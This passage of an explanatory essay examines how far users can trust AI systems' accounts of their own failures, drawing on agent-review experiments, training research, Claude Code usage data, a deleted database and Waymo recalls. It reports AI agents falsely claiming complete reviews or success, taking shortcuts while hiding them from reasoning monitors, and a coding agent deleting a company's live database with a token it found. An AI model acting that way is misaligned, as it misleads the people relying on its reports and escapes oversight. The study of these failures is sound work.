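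| What the agent did and reported | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most faults. This is partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the faults were hard to spot, and a different mix of jobs may also have affected the other rows. But an admission like "I did not open 12 of the files" helps a customer decide what to check, whereas "I reviewed everything" gives them no reason to check at all. The researchers made these jobs long and tedious after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably, so the rates shouldn't be applied to short tasks like reading one contract.

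Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, checked agents' claims of success against the final state of the system they were working on. Agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures in some customer service tasks, but in only 3% in a telecoms setting where the customer also had to take actions. Asking a second AI to catch the false claims worked badly. Given one false success and one other run, the best judge would rank the false success as more suspicious only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges relied partly on confident closing language, which human readers also see.

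Developers now measure whether their models report failures truthfully. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (published accounts of a model's testing) for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". Anthropic also acknowledges in the cards that Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours it found in coding work.

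The newest models seem to cheat less often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra took illegitimate shortcuts 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time. The test did not measure whether the models would have admitted to cheating.

### Training models to admit failures

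In 2025, OpenAI trained models to write a separate "confession" after their main answer. According to *Split Personality Training*, training rewarded the confession only for honesty and kept that reward separate from the reward for the task. Otherwise, a model that lost points for admitting a shortcut would learn not to admit it. The confessions seldom missed misbehaviour (they had a low false negative rate).

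However, a model can only confess to failures it recognises. An assistant can confess to skipping a page on purpose, but not to misreading a blurred 8 as a 3 without noticing. For the office worker, unnoticed errors may be more common than deliberate ones.

Other researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and found that the models also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives. *Split Personality Training* proposes a third method, which trains an add-on to report honestly and keeps it switched off while the model does its main work, so the training can't make the model worse at that work.

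Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a method that trains a model to mention any cue that influences its answer, such as a professor's opinion. When later training rewarded models for exploiting such cues, all of them learned to do so. The method did not prevent these shortcuts, but models trained with it almost always reported them. The training also generalized to cues it had not included.

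It is harder to tell how well such training works in products. OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It included impossible tasks in the training of o3's successor and rewarded the model for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. We can't say whether such training helped, because we have no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. Admitting that a task is impossible may also be easier to learn than admitting that it was tedious.

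Training can also make reports less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Vocabulary associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts rose by 26%.

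If those features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, the number rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. Shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. Those it openly mentioned fell from 89 to about 80, so anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google's stated policy is to avoid training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*.

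Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning, which makes that reasoning weaker evidence, though still useful. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the models it has tested that are best able to do this, and as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

### Outside evidence for an account

A false account can restore trust if users can't tell it from a true one, as Pareek and colleagues' fictional update notice did. A company that chose its assistant's explanations by customers' trust ratings would create a pressure much like Google's accidental penalty, because it would select explanations that sounded right, whether or not they were true.

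A fluent account should change the worker's mind only a little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the worker thinks there is a 40% chance that the amendment caused the error in contract 501. The assistant would name the amendment as the cause 90% of the time if it was, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. The second figure is high because the worker has just complained about the amendment. After reading "I overlooked the amendment", the worker should raise the estimate from 40% to only 50%. The same answer would be more informative if the worker had asked "What went wrong?" without mentioning the amendment.

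The worker could instead learn from experience how often the assistant's accounts of its errors are true, but a reliable assistant makes few errors to explain. By the 3/n rule, 30 accounts that all turned out to be true would support the claim that no more than about 10% are false. At an error rate of 0.1%, collecting 30 accounts would take about 30,000 contracts. Users of a more reliable system can therefore learn less from experience about the quality of its explanations, and they need other evidence.

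**Logs.** A record of the pages the assistant opened can confirm or refute a claim like "I skipped the pages after the signatures" in a minute. It is better evidence that the assistant missed something than that it understood what it read. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, agents reported a planted fault 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. So for about one in six of the agents that had read all the evidence, a log would show complete reading despite the failure. A log of opened pages is useless if the software always gives the model the whole contract at once. The software around the model should keep the log, because agents in one real incident faked records of their own actions.

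**Reproduced errors.** One rerun of contract 501 with a clean scan could come out right by luck, so the worker should run it ten times with each scan. If the assistant gets the date wrong eight times with the blurred scan and never with the clean one, the scan is almost certainly the cause, whatever explanation the assistant gave. If the clean scan makes no difference, the worker can move the amendment into the main text and try again. Each run should start in a new conversation so that the assistant can't copy the corrected date from an earlier one. Ten runs may not be enough for an intermittent error. If the assistant fails on this contract one time in six, the worker needs 17 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error even once.

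**Tests after a fix.** Suppose the maker announces that the assistant now reads amendments, which it used to miss one time in six. If the assistant then gets 17 different contracts with amendments right, the fix has probably done something, because the old version would have done that less than 5% of the time. But 17 successes don't rule out an error rate of 16%.

The office can also rerun the 501 contracts it has already checked. It already knows the right answers, so the rerun takes almost no reading time. New errors would show that the fix had broken something. If the maker used contract 501 to develop the fix, a correct answer on that contract proves very little, and new contracts with amendments are a better test.

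None of these checks works on an account as vague as "I gave too little weight to the relevant passage". The worker can ask the assistant which other contracts are at risk for the same reason and test its answer. If the assistant can't name a recognisable group of contracts, the worker should treat the failure as unexplained.

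## Surveys, usage data and reports of real failures

In most of the experiments, researchers planned the errors and participants had little to lose by following a wrong answer. Surveys, diaries and usage data cover products that people use in their own lives, and companies sometimes publish explanations of unplanned failures. But nobody assigns explanations at random in these settings, so it is harder to tell what an explanation changed.

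### What users say they want

Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied everyday, low-cost software that adapts to its users. The 21 people they interviewed tended to think that looking at an explanation would take more effort than it would be worth, and they didn't always need one to understand the software. Another 14 people then kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

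This is roughly what the cost example for the contract assistant predicts for a very reliable system. But 7% is an average over all the entries, so demand could still be strong after failures. If 5% of the entries described a mistake, and people wanted an explanation every time, those entries would account for most of the 7%.

People express much more interest in explanations when they don't have to read any. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 2,475 people in the United States and Britain about AI systems they had only read about. In the first of seven studies, participants rated how important it was that an AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 out of 5 for parole decisions, 3 for political news reporting and 2 for organising pictures. Later studies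 confirmed that people care more about explanations when the stakes are high, and when the AI allocates something scarce, such as vaccines.

One study found that the demand for explanations falls only slightly as a system becomes more accurate. The 261 participants considered systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and average demand never fell below 3.72 out of 5. The study doesn't show what people would want from a system that is right 99.9% of the time.

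In two further studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. On average they preferred accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high, although those were also the cases where they had most wanted explanations. The preference was surprisingly weak, given that one end of the slider described an AI that was "not at all accurate". In both studies, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. Many participants probably used the slider to express a general leaning. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made accuracy sound more attractive.

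According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, members of the public who discussed the same choice in citizens' juries thought explanations would help people improve their future prospects and help humans find and correct biases. Greater accuracy wouldn't meet these needs. Someone who is refused a loan, for example, may want to know what to change before applying again, even if the refusal was correct. Jurors had less use for such explanations in healthcare, and may have cared more about getting the right answer there.

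None of these surveys put people in the position of the office worker, who doesn't have to give up accuracy to get an explanation.

### How people say they react to false statements

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. The survey ran between December 2024 and January 2025 and used ChatGPT as its example. They recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 94% of the participants lived in Germany or Switzerland. Five had never used a language model, which left 187 users.

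When Ryser and colleagues asked respondents how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% reported a significant one.

Only 68% of the users said they had encountered a hallucination, while the rest had not or weren't sure. If the trust figures cover all 187 users, many of those whose trust was unchanged may have had no failure to react to. Among users who had encountered a hallucination, the share whose trust didn't change could then be anywhere from 25% to 72%, so the figures don't establish that half of all users keep their trust after a failure.

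The survey itself caused some of the losses, because it included an example of a hallucination and a few participants who hadn't known about the problem lost trust when they saw it. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts and wondered whether to stop using it. This person had learned about a general weakness without catching ChatGPT in a particular mistake, so the example worked as a capability explanation, and the loss of trust was probably justified.

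Unchanged trust can also be reasonable. Most users (82%) already knew that language models hallucinate, and someone who expects occasional errors has little reason to think worse of a model after seeing one. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the context rather than to distrust everything. For example, one participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be right. However, only 11% of participants, about 20 people, described adapting their trust in this way.

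These participants adjusted to the stakes, which does not show that they knew where the model errs. Checking every important answer protects a person even on subjects where the model is unreliable, but it takes a lot of work. What people say about checking may also differ from what they do. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

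### What users do as they gain experience

Companies can directly observe how users check an AI's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

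Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next. Anthropic thinks people switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This makes sense, because a user who has to approve every action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt.

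The most common reason for interrupting Claude, in 32% of cases, was to give it missing technical information or correct it, while 17% of interruptions came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users were merely becoming complacent, we might expect them to interrupt less. But the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and nobody counted the errors that users didn't interrupt.

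The rise in automatic approval doesn't show that anyone's trust grew, either, because only people who kept using the product reached 750 sessions. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically, the other 80 never do, and nobody changes. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the rate of automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%. Some of the 50 who left may have lost trust after a bad failure, and their departure would raise the rate among those who remained.

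The users who stayed were also unusually active. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its analysis five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic lists other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and some of the change in approval may come from people adjusting a default setting to suit them. Claude Code also improved between a user's first session and their 750th.

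Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closer to showing calibrated trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If trust is calibrated, people should step in less as the system gets better. But Claude itself classified the sessions as successes or failures, and the tasks may have changed over those months.

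To separate trust from selection, Anthropic could follow the same people over time and compare their approval settings at session 50 and session 750. To study recovery, it could compare how each person supervised Claude just before a serious error, just after it and a month later. It would also have to count the people who left.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a less flattering picture of how people supervise Claude. Users approved 97% of its requests for permission, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. A plan is easier to judge than a single technical command, and users may reject a plan that contains no mistake because they prefer another approach.

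An approval rate of 97% could be sensible if nearly all the requests were safe. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

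This resembles the decline in attention in the experiments on automation complacency, but with a modern AI agent and many more people. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all requests. If the testers refused safe requests at that rate, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one. That is far too weak a signal to catch rare errors efficiently. However, the testers had no project of their own to protect, and might have been more careful with one. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

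### What a reported failure can show

Usage figures average over thousands of people, most of whom have not experienced a serious failure. Reports of real failures show what happened afterwards, including whether the explanation was accurate and whether the fault came back.

It is hard to learn from these sources how an explanation affected trust. We would need a comparison group of similar users who experienced the same failure but received no explanation, and companies usually publish an explanation for everyone at once. Explanations also tend to coincide with a fix, a refund or a new product from a competitor. The failures that become news are mostly serious ones that angered customers, so they are a poor guide to how people react to ordinary errors.

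### A coding tool that got worse

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| In effect | Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Claude put less reasoning effort into each task by default | Shorter waits | Users found it less intelligent |
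| 26 March to 10 April | The software cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug kept clearing it, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction told Claude to write less | Shorter output | Worse code |

Before giving this explanation, Anthropic implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. The company then said it had made changes to shorten waits and respond to feedback, and had announced them in its public list of updates. This account was true of the first change in the table, but it left out the bug. Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency.

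The final account is much better than the earlier ones. It names specific changes and gives dates, and Anthropic ran tests to support it. Engineers removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and found that the instruction to write less had lowered performance on one evaluation by 3%. A newer Claude model also found the bug when they gave it the faulty code to review.

Customers couldn't repeat those tests, but they could use the dates to check the account. If the account is complete, Claude Code should have worked normally between 10 and 16 April, when none of the three changes was in effect, and again after 20 April. A user who had run the same ten tasks every few days could have tested this. One customer quoted by Nolan wrote after the announcement that the tool had been barely usable for "the past couple of days", which would be after the last fix. There might have been a fourth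 problem, or the customer might have been using an old version or had a run of bad luck.

The account also did not settle some users' suspicion that Anthropic was short of computing power and had been rationing it. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models and that the problems had specific technical causes. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since two of the three changes were meant to save time or computation, and Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. An explanation can correctly identify which change caused a fault without covering why the company was under pressure to make such changes, and a customer needs to know both to predict the next fault.

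Anthropic reversed the changes, reset customers' usage limits and promised more testing and gradual releases. Some customers said they had already cancelled their subscriptions, and others still had doubts: "I appreciate the postmortem, but I don’t trust that all issues have been resolved." Nobody has published figures on how many left or came back. Even with such figures, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the explanation, because Anthropic published it on the same day that it reset the limits and OpenAI released a new model.

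Customers also had a reason for doubt unrelated to the quality of the explanation. Seven months earlier, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) had attributed an earlier decline to three infrastructure bugs. Different bugs caused the 2026 decline, so the 2025 explanation could have been entirely true and its fixes fully successful without preventing it. But Anthropic was slow to detect both declines, and wrote each time that it had at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A customer who had read both accounts could reasonably expect to notice the next decline before Anthropic confirmed it.

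The same episode shows that usage data can mislead as a measure of trust. After Anthropic lowered the default effort, it added notices telling people they could raise it again, but most users kept the lower setting. Few of them can have thought it over and decided the lower setting was good enough, since customers later told the company they preferred the higher one.

### A deleted database

In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent deleted it in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The backups seemed to be gone as well.

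PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why it had done this and published its reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment and had not verified this. A model's account of its own failure can be false even when it is plausible and reads like a frank confession. Clearly, no check by the agent prevented the deletion, but it is much harder to establish whether the agent had "guessed" anything.

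Railway gave a different kind of explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab, writing for the company, says the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account. Users who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older route that deleted data immediately. The same command made the backups look unavailable.

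Most of this can be checked. Railway has a record of the command and can repeat it on a test database. The recovery of the data also supports Railway's statement that it keeps separate backups for disasters. The account is weak where it describes the agent's thinking. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, but Railway could not know this any better than Crane could.

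The two explanations lead to different precautions. Someone who accepts the agent's account might instruct it to verify every command, and then depend on it to follow that instruction. Someone who accepts Railway's account would give the agent a token that can't reach the live database, which works regardless of the agent's reasoning.

Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those made through the older route. This makes the agent's errors less harmful without making the agent more reliable. If an undo button in the contract example reduced the loss from 100 euros to 10, checking would become worthwhile at a 20% risk of error instead of 2%. A customer could therefore sensibly check the agent less after Railway's change without trusting it more. The delay only helps if somebody notices the deletion within the 48 hours.

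Crane's attitude to Railway recovered quickly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), he announced the recovery of the data on 27 April, wrote that he had always loved Railway's tools and proposed working together to improve them. He was responding to getting his data back, so this is little evidence of the effect of Railway's explanation, and no evidence of whether he would let an AI agent near a live database again. PocketOS, Railway and the makers of Cursor and Claude all had a part in this failure, so a single question about trust "in the system" would mix up trust in four companies.

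### Driverless cars and school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis are a better test of explanations for a very reliable system, because the company publishes its safety record and other organisations recorded its failures. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights to let children on or off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars in Georgia and Texas repeatedly stopped for such buses but then drove on too early.

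Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the passage quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could determine that a waiting car was in the bus's way and should move on.

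This explanation of the failure is unusually useful because it identifies a situation anybody can recognise and shows that the cars' sensors weren't the problem, since the cars had seen the bus and stopped. Waymo updated the software in November and formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

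The violations continued. In a letter that NHTSA has published, the Austin school district complained of five that happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo didn't finish updating its cars until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved the old software, but the later violations can't have. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had counted at least 19 violations by early December and 23 by late January. That is four more in about five weeks of school, a rate not much slower than before.

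A Waymo case shows how a failure can return after a company has explained and fixed it. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out.

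The car passed the bus because of a human's wrong answer, not the cause given in the recall report. Waymo's explanation may have been true of the earlier violations, and its update may have removed that cause. But anyone who thought the explanation covered every way a Waymo could pass a school bus would have trusted the repaired cars too much.

Waymo responded to criticism partly by pointing to its overall record, which is very good. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's figures for more than 220 million miles without a human driver, through March 2026. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo puts the difference at 47 crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had 50. Three is a small enough number for chance to matter, but the reduction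 is probably still at least 80%.

Illegally passing a school bus doesn't appear in crash statistics unless the car hits something, so nobody could have found this fault in Waymo's cars from their crash record. A more relevant figure is the share of school buses that the cars pass illegally. Waymo told a local news station in January that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters every week. If that means 2,000 a week, there would have been about 46,000 between mid-August and late January. The 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta would then be about 0.07% of encounters, although nobody knows how many violations went unrecorded elsewhere.

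By that estimate, the cars were right more than 99.9% of the time even around school buses, but the schools still had good reason to object. A single error could kill a child, so the acceptable error rate is far lower than for contracts. Human drivers are also a poor standard, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January.

The schools responded to the specific risk. Atlanta's district told its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop, and both districts asked the company not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Neither request depended on a view about how safe the cars are in general, and Waymo's passengers could reasonably go on using the taxis in the evening.

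In a second kind of incident, Waymo argued that its car had done better than a person would have. On 23 January, one of its cars hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before it hit her, and that, by its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation, partly into how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison covers only how quickly the car reacted once the child appeared, and a more cautious driver might already have been going slower than 17.

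On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the school bus update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Both statements can be true if the November 2025 update failed and later changes succeeded. Before those changes, Austin alone was recording about one violation a week. At that rate, about 20 school weeks without one would be almost impossible by chance. However, citations are not the same as recorded violations, and violations would also fall if Waymo's cars were meeting fewer school buses. NHTSA can settle this by comparing violations per school bus encounter across software versions.
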